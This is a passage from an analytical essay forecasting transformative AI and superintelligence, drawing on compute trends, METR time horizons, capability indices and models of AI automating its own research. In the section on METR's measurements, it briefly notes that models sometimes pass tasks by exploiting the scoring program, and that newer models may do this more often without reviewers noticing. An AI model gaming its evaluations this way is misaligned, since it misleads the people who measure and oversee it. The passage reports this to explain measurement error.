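Money is the easiest limit to calculate. On Cotra's assumptions, a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.25 billion. If each dollar buys 32% more computing every year, spending on the largest run must grow 2.7-fold a year for its computing to keep growing 3.6-fold a year. Spending would then reach $300 billion, about 1% of American output, around the end of 2030. After that, if spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, computing would grow 1.36-fold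 a year.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expects growth in computing to start slowing at about that time, roughly four years after it appeared. The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowing as early as 2027. He has not given the figures in the last column below, which assume that spending on the largest run keeps pace only with the economy from the start of 2027. All three columns assume that algorithms continue to improve threefold a year, and they again give the wait in years from mid-2025:

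| Requirement with 2025 algorithms | No slowing | Spending limit at the end of 2030 | Spending limit from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 6.1 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 9.0 | 11.5 | 14.2 |

Slower spending delays the easiest target by about a year at most but can delay the hardest by five years. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress slowed too, which is plausible because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. If spending reaches its limit at the end of 2030 and algorithms then improve only 1.5-fold a year, reaching 10^36 FLOP takes 17 years instead of 11.5, which moves the date from about 2037 to 2042.

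The supply of chips and electricity could limit training runs before money does. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a 100-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. A run of 10^30 FLOP would take 290 million such chips and about 400 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity consumption of the United States. More efficient chips and longer runs would reduce these requirements, but developers also have to wait for new chip factories, power stations and grid connections. Forecasters who expect physical computing alone to reach 10^30 FLOP by 2030 need to explain where the power will come from.

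Data may be the tightest limit for the longer horizons. Cotra's medium-horizon run needs about 10^14 examples of nine hours each, or 100 billion years of experience. That is about 30 million times the text used to train GPT-3, and more than human records contain. Networks would have to generate the experience in simulated environments or by working on real tasks. Cotra assumes in her probabilities that developers have the data and environments they need.

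These limits can also make the yearly chance of transformative AI fall once rapid spending growth ends. Cotra's 2022 probabilities imply a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year during the 2040s. She explained that spending can rise quickly while it is still low, but not for long once a single training run costs tens of billions of dollars. Some readers thought this drop was too sharp, since nobody knows when the rapid growth will end.

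Governments could also slow growth on purpose, because only a few expensive factories make the most advanced chips. Cotra did not model this, so her dates hold only if no outside event interrupts AI research.

### How the dates compare with recent models

Moravec's first predicted date was wrong. The dates Kurzweil and Legg predicted are only now arriving, and they look much more plausible than they did in 2020. All three based their estimates on the brain's computing speed and left out the computation needed for training, so an accurate date would be partly luck.

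Cotra's forecast of physical computing power was very good. A billion dollars at her projected prices buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26. The faster algorithmic progress since 2020 leaves little reason to keep her median date of 2052 for transformative AI, although transformative AI in her sense has not arrived and 2052 is still too far off for the forecast to have failed.

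The anchors are harder to test. With 243-fold better algorithms, the largest training run of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's 2020 terms, 12 times the median of the lifetime anchor. The models of that year solved Olympiad problems at the gold-medal level, but they did not raise economic growth to near 30%. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though not decisively, because the anchor also allowed for much larger requirements.

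Such comparisons are becoming less reliable because developers now improve models in ways that the size of the pretraining run doesn't reflect. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Redwood Research thinks GPT-5 probably did not start from a much better pretrained network than its predecessors, and sees this as a sign that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Forecasts based only on pretraining budgets would have underestimated the models of 2025.

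Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are now working on tasks that take hours. This confuses the length of a task with H, the length of a training example. A network trained on short examples may still learn to complete long tasks. The 2025 training runs also used only about 1/80 of this anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP. If Epoch's growth rates hold, the largest runs will reach it in 2027.

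## Estimating arrival by neural networks from measured capability

Estimates from computing power depend on how much computing power is needed, which nobody has observed. Forecasters can avoid this problem by extending a trend in what neural networks can already do. They usually use METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that LEAP's panelists also forecast. If the trend continues, sometime between late 2027 and spring 2030 models will complete half of the software tasks that take a person a working year, though such models would not necessarily be superhuman.

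### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a program can score, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

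ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β shows how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we take the first figure as exactly 16, two halvings of the task length raise the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so each halving doubles the odds:

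| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1:1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2:1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 4:1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 16:1 | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 96:1 | 99% |

On this curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents instead fail at a constant rate, which would put the same model's 99% horizon at about 14 minutes.

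The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every task at its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

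### The record so far

The table gives the 50% horizons of leading models. Most of the figures come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
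| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | March 2026, when METR tested it | At least 16 hours |

Mythos Preview is the last model on this version of the chart. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that models at that level fail.

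Forecasters disagree about how fast the horizon doubles, mainly because they use different periods:

| Doubling time | Data behind it |
|---|---|
| About 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025, on the original tasks |
| 196 days | Models since 2019, on the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, on the same suite |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, on the same suite |
| 4 and 4.5 months | Judgements by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project in April 2026 |

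The first figure is from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the next three are from METR (2026). The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it covers the shortest period and METR calculated it before correcting, in March 2026, a fitting mistake that had inflated some recent values. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* used the original tasks and found doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

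In the table of models, the horizon grew tenfold between GPT-4 and o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and eighteenfold between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. The acceleration coincides with the spread of reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning. Part of it could be temporary, since developers can't keep raising reinforcement learning's share of their computing budgets forever.

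Forecasts that relied on the slower trend have recently been too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### Extending the trend to a working year

The extrapolation needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time:

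waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or 7.0 doublings. Starting from 16 hours in mid-March 2026, the dates are:

| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% success | 1.3 | July 2026 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
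| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success, starting from 4 hours | 9.0 | May 2028 | March 2029 | June 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the 50% date for a working year by 29 months. Uncertainty in the starting value matters less. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to these three lengths of work and to a working day, and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. That range reflects only which models are in the data, so it understates the total uncertainty.

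A 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace a software engineer for a year. The model would still fail half of the year-long tasks, and a company might not find out until it had paid for much of the work. METR also compares models with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers. A company's own engineers know its code and customers, so they often finish the same task faster. A task that takes a freelancer a year might take them only months.

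The date also applies mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Estimating a date for high-level machine intelligence would require extrapolating from the domains with the shortest horizons.

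The horizon also cannot show that a model is superhuman in quality. A task's length on this scale is the time a person takes to do it, or an expert's estimate of that time. A problem that no human could solve has no length, so even a very long horizon shows only that a model can do what people could do given enough time. The model might still do that work much faster and in many copies, like the emulations in the first section.

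### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model uses the same set of results to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI system is. Unlike hours of work, its points have no everyday meaning, but the index can keep rising after any single benchmark runs out of hard tasks. In Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

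The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two growth rates for the leading score. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The rates can then be converted:

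- 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.
- 16.4 points a year is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

For a doubling time of 89 days, the index would have to rise about 20 points a year, and for one of seven months, it would have to rise fewer than 9. The index therefore best fits a doubling time of about four months, which makes July 2028 the most reasonable of the three 50% dates for a working year.

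This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters derived the five-point rule from the models on METR's chart, and two steady trends over the same models will always agree once one is converted into the other. The index does add evidence about the months since METR's suite reached its limit, and it shows no slowdown. Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to catching up with competitors.

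A single index also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra leads overall because of its mathematics score of 170, but it scores 164 on software, below Fable 5.1's 167. At five points per doubling, that three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress towards an automated coder.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed use of time horizons. Its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI system capable enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need, and the project's model converts it into the effective computing power required (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

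*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how sensitive the result is to these choices. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both had lowered their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

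His median also requires the doublings to speed up. In April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Even if the horizon doubled every four months starting in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, it would not reach 2,000 hours until the summer of 2029, a year after his median. The horizon could grow faster if skills needed for month-long tasks carry over to year-long ones, or if AI speeds up research. The project's forecasters acknowledge that people disagree strongly about this, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

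For these reasons they added two measures in August 2026, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate the doubling time of uplift minus one. For example, if uplift rises from 1.5 to 5, uplift minus one rises from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. With the new measures, their dates became only slightly earlier.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger revision in November. It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the first section's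 definition of superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. METR's estimate of how much AI already accelerates Anthropic's research influenced the revision more than any new time horizon did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 less than a 50% chance.

The project's forecasts have a short track record. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in.

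At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, counting from the scenario's publication, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depended on the averaging method. For the same 2025 data, averaging over categories gave about 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The grades also cover only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over research, so they do not test its most important claim.

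### Whether METR's tasks can support the forecast

Few of METR's tasks are long, and the human times for long tasks are more often estimates. Across the whole suite, METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid measured time. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 changes the arrival date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

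In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus calls it a flawed premise to rank problems by how long people take, and AI does fail at some tasks that take people seconds. Nguyen and Fithian nevertheless found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well across METR's tasks, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easy range, so METR's chart exaggerates progress in those years, though not necessarily since then.

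Scores also depend on how METR counts cheating. A model sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. If reviewers rejected one success in five at every task length, a 16-hour horizon would fall to 9.6 hours on the curve above. At four months per doubling, that would delay the forecast by three months. The effect would be larger if newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss it, because the estimated doubling time would then be too short. Counting every cheating run as a failure can also make the horizon too low, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating.

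The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges this, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the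 two with the highest ECI scores.

Companies have begun to publish data on real research tasks. Naam estimates from these data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. ECI scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. METR's curve can turn them into rough horizons if we place each range at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

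| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's criticism is therefore right about reliable work, but what models can sometimes do grew rapidly. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the two ranges. Researchers may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

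The forecast depends heavily on whether performance on real work only lags METR's trend or also improves more slowly. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so the 80% date for a working year would move from March 2029 to about November 2030. If reliability on real work keeps growing as slowly as these figures suggest, the date would be decades away. This evidence deserves more weight than METR's trend in forecasts of dependable automation, but not in forecasts of dangerous abilities, because a model that succeeds half the time can still do harm.

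Yann LeCun argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, however well they score. One of his reasons is that they write their answers piece by piece, so errors accumulate. If each step has a chance e of a fatal error, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. This weakness is real, but time horizons show that it is not a fixed limit. If the rate of unrecoverable errors is constant within a task, the increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours means that models now make them about 240 times less often per hour of human work.

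LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, so a system trained mainly on text lacks the understanding that people and animals get from seeing and acting. METR's software tasks hardly test this understanding, so success on them doesn't refute his argument. He proposes instead neural networks that learn to predict the consequences of actions from video and other sensory data. If he is right, neural networks will still reach human-level AI, but later. A forecaster who gives him a 30% chance of being right should estimate the probability of human-level AI by a given year as 0.7 times the trend-based probability plus 0.3 times the probability that the new designs will have succeeded by then.

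## Adding the effect of AI that does AI research

The expert surveys imply a typical gap of 15 to 23 years between human-level AI and superintelligence. If machines take over AI research, the gap could shrink to months. How much it shrinks depends on whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to make the next one come sooner.

### Good's argument and its weak step

The classic case for a short gap comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965. The central passage, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, has four steps:

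1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two if better machines are possible, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. If the first redesign adds ten points to some measure of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, arguing that even full automation of research need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

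Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman, so taken literally it covers only what happens after superintelligence arrives, which limits its use for timelines. Modern versions start from AI that can replace the staff of a leading AI company. Such a system does not have to practise law or repair a roof, so it could arrive before high-level machine intelligence.

### A model of the feedback

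*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) works out when the fourth step holds. It assumes that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so progress comes only from better software. It begins with a toy example in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its software is twice as efficient. The same chips can then run two systems, which together write two papers a month.

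Suppose each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18). The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Any number of these doublings takes less than eight months in total, so the toy model predicts infinite progress within eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop progress at some unknown point.

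The full model replaces papers with the total research ever done, W, and efficiency with a broader software level, S. A gain in ability counts as a doubling of S if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. The parameter r is the number of times S doubles when W doubles:

S = constant × W^r

For S to double, W must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled its output. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is therefore:

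time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates by itself. The table assumes the first doubling after full automation takes a month, Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure. If it took two months, all the times would be twice as long.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
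|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even with r at 0.7, software improves 32-fold within a year. The threshold matters much more for a 1,024-fold gain, which takes months if r is above it and years if r is below it. Nobody knows how large a gain separates an automated researcher from a superintelligence, so we couldn't calculate the lag between them even if we knew r exactly.

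Forecasters can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields fall on both sides of the threshold: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson add allowances for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which brings their range to about 1 to 4. Each allowance could double r, but both are rough guesses.

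The one-month doubling is also uncertain. The chips that train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach millions within a few years. But if the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, and research would speed up much less at first.

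### What AI companies report about their own research

Present systems do only part of the work, and most of the evidence about how much comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detail:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | Leaves out who decided what to build |
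| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, so almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times the output they would have without AI | Self-assessment; Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the scoring in advance |
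| Choosing the next step in 129 research sessions | Better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, 64% for that of April 2026 | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone off course, and another Claude model was the judge |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup on the fourth task, so Claude is already superhuman at this kind of optimisation. Research as a whole speeds up by much less than 52 times. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, the whole job is only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review is now the constraint.

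OpenAI's figures also show rapid change from a low base. Its agents' success rates on research tasks of a few hours, given in the previous section, roughly doubled or more between March and October 2026. In July the company reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This indicates how much OpenAI values the work, but the company did not report how much it sped up research.

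### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether AI progress could now accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. The lead author works at METR, and most of the others are academic economists. They measure ability in ECI points and argue, roughly, that doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is about 1, and research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. Without more staff or chips, that extra effort must come from the 4.5 points gained, so each point must add about 15% to research effort.

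The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain in productivity over that period works out to 9% for each point. At that rate, one doubling of efficiency adds nearly 50% to research effort, rather than the required 100%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

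The calculation is sensitive to the fourfold gain and the rate of algorithmic progress. The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's staff poll, but technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The table shows the strength of the feedback for different combinations of the two, still assuming that research effort triples each year. Acceleration sustains itself if the value is above 1.

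| Algorithmic progress | Twofold productivity gain | Fourfold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds the threshold, and it is probably too favourable. Research effort has very likely more than tripled since companies began to use so much AI labour, which lowers the return on each unit of effort. However, an average over 16 points hides recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of them would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The negative finding is reasonable for the whole period but is weak evidence about the next year or two.

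### What researchers expected in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first assists with programming and then gradually becomes an independent developer. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

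Their views on the obstacles differed largely by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, while academics more often thought conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. Company researchers said they had themselves seen earlier objections fail. Academics pointed to decades of unkept promises in AI, and one said that raising such scenarios could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, which need to impress investors, while academic reviewers reward scepticism.

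The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many people accept them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also defined automated research loosely, as AI that contributes meaningfully to developing leading models. Coding assistants arguably do that already, so agreement that such AI is coming is weak evidence about full automation.

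### Computing power for experiments

Eleven of the interviewees named computing power as a possible limit. AI researchers need it to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its products took only 10%.

The model above can include this limit by assuming that, with a fixed number of chips, research output rises only with the square root of the AI workforce. Doubling the software then raises output by 41% instead of 100%, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. Each doubling would take 16% longer than the last with the image-recognition value of 1.4, and 11% less time with an r of 3.

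Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whether this is enough to sustain the explosion depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. There is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula ability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further has no effect until developers get more chips. More optimistically, they suggest that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers might find other kinds of algorithms.

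Companies will keep buying chips, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. Assuming that hardware stays fixed therefore underestimates the chance of an explosion. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the extra hardware arrives slowly compared with a doubling time of weeks.

### Slow tests in the real world

Some delays don't shrink when researchers think faster. If training a new model takes three months, there can be only four generations a year. A more efficient algorithm can train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time, but using part of the gain for one leaves less for the other.

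Slow feedback from outside the computer is a further difficulty. An automated researcher can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a medical treatment or a business plan works can take years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that affect the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed for AI to keep improving AI. The result could be a machine that is far better than people at programming, mathematics and AI research but lacks the breadth of a superintelligence, because it remains ordinary at work where data are scarce and results come slowly. Getting from that machine to superintelligence would take at least as long as collecting the missing data, unless the narrow system discovers how to learn from far fewer examples.

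### Research judgement

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. One argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

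In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that tested both skills on the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. Claude agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The resulting method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An exact score lets agents find good ideas by trying many of them, which is much harder when nobody can define success in advance.

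Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research without outstanding judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Amdahl's law supports this up to a point. If people kept only the 5% of the work that consists of choosing directions, and AI did the rest instantly, research could go up to 20 times faster. Ten years of progress would then take six months, provided that chips and tests kept up. Further improvements in AI would not raise this limit, because people would not choose directions any faster. A self-sustaining explosion requires machines to take over the judgement as well.

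### From automated research to superintelligence

The shortest published lags are months long. Eth and Davidson think the first systems that fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, if r is above 1 and the bottlenecks can be overcome. The AI 2027 scenario puts superintelligence a year after automated coding, or about a year and a half after it if progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, as it did in 2025.

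Other forecasters doubt that research will accelerate so sharply. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These figures don't measure the lag, but someone who thinks even a tripling unlikely should not assume a lag of a few months. The survey lags of 15 to 23 years are the longest, but they start from high-level machine intelligence, and few of the respondents had probably worked through a model of automated research.

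Converting a lag into a date requires a starting date for automated research. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an over 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Counting from the end of 2028, a lag of six months gives mid-2029. A lag of 4.5 years, the model's estimate for a 1,024-fold gain when r is 0.7, gives mid-2033. The survey lags give dates from the end of 2043 to the end of 2051.

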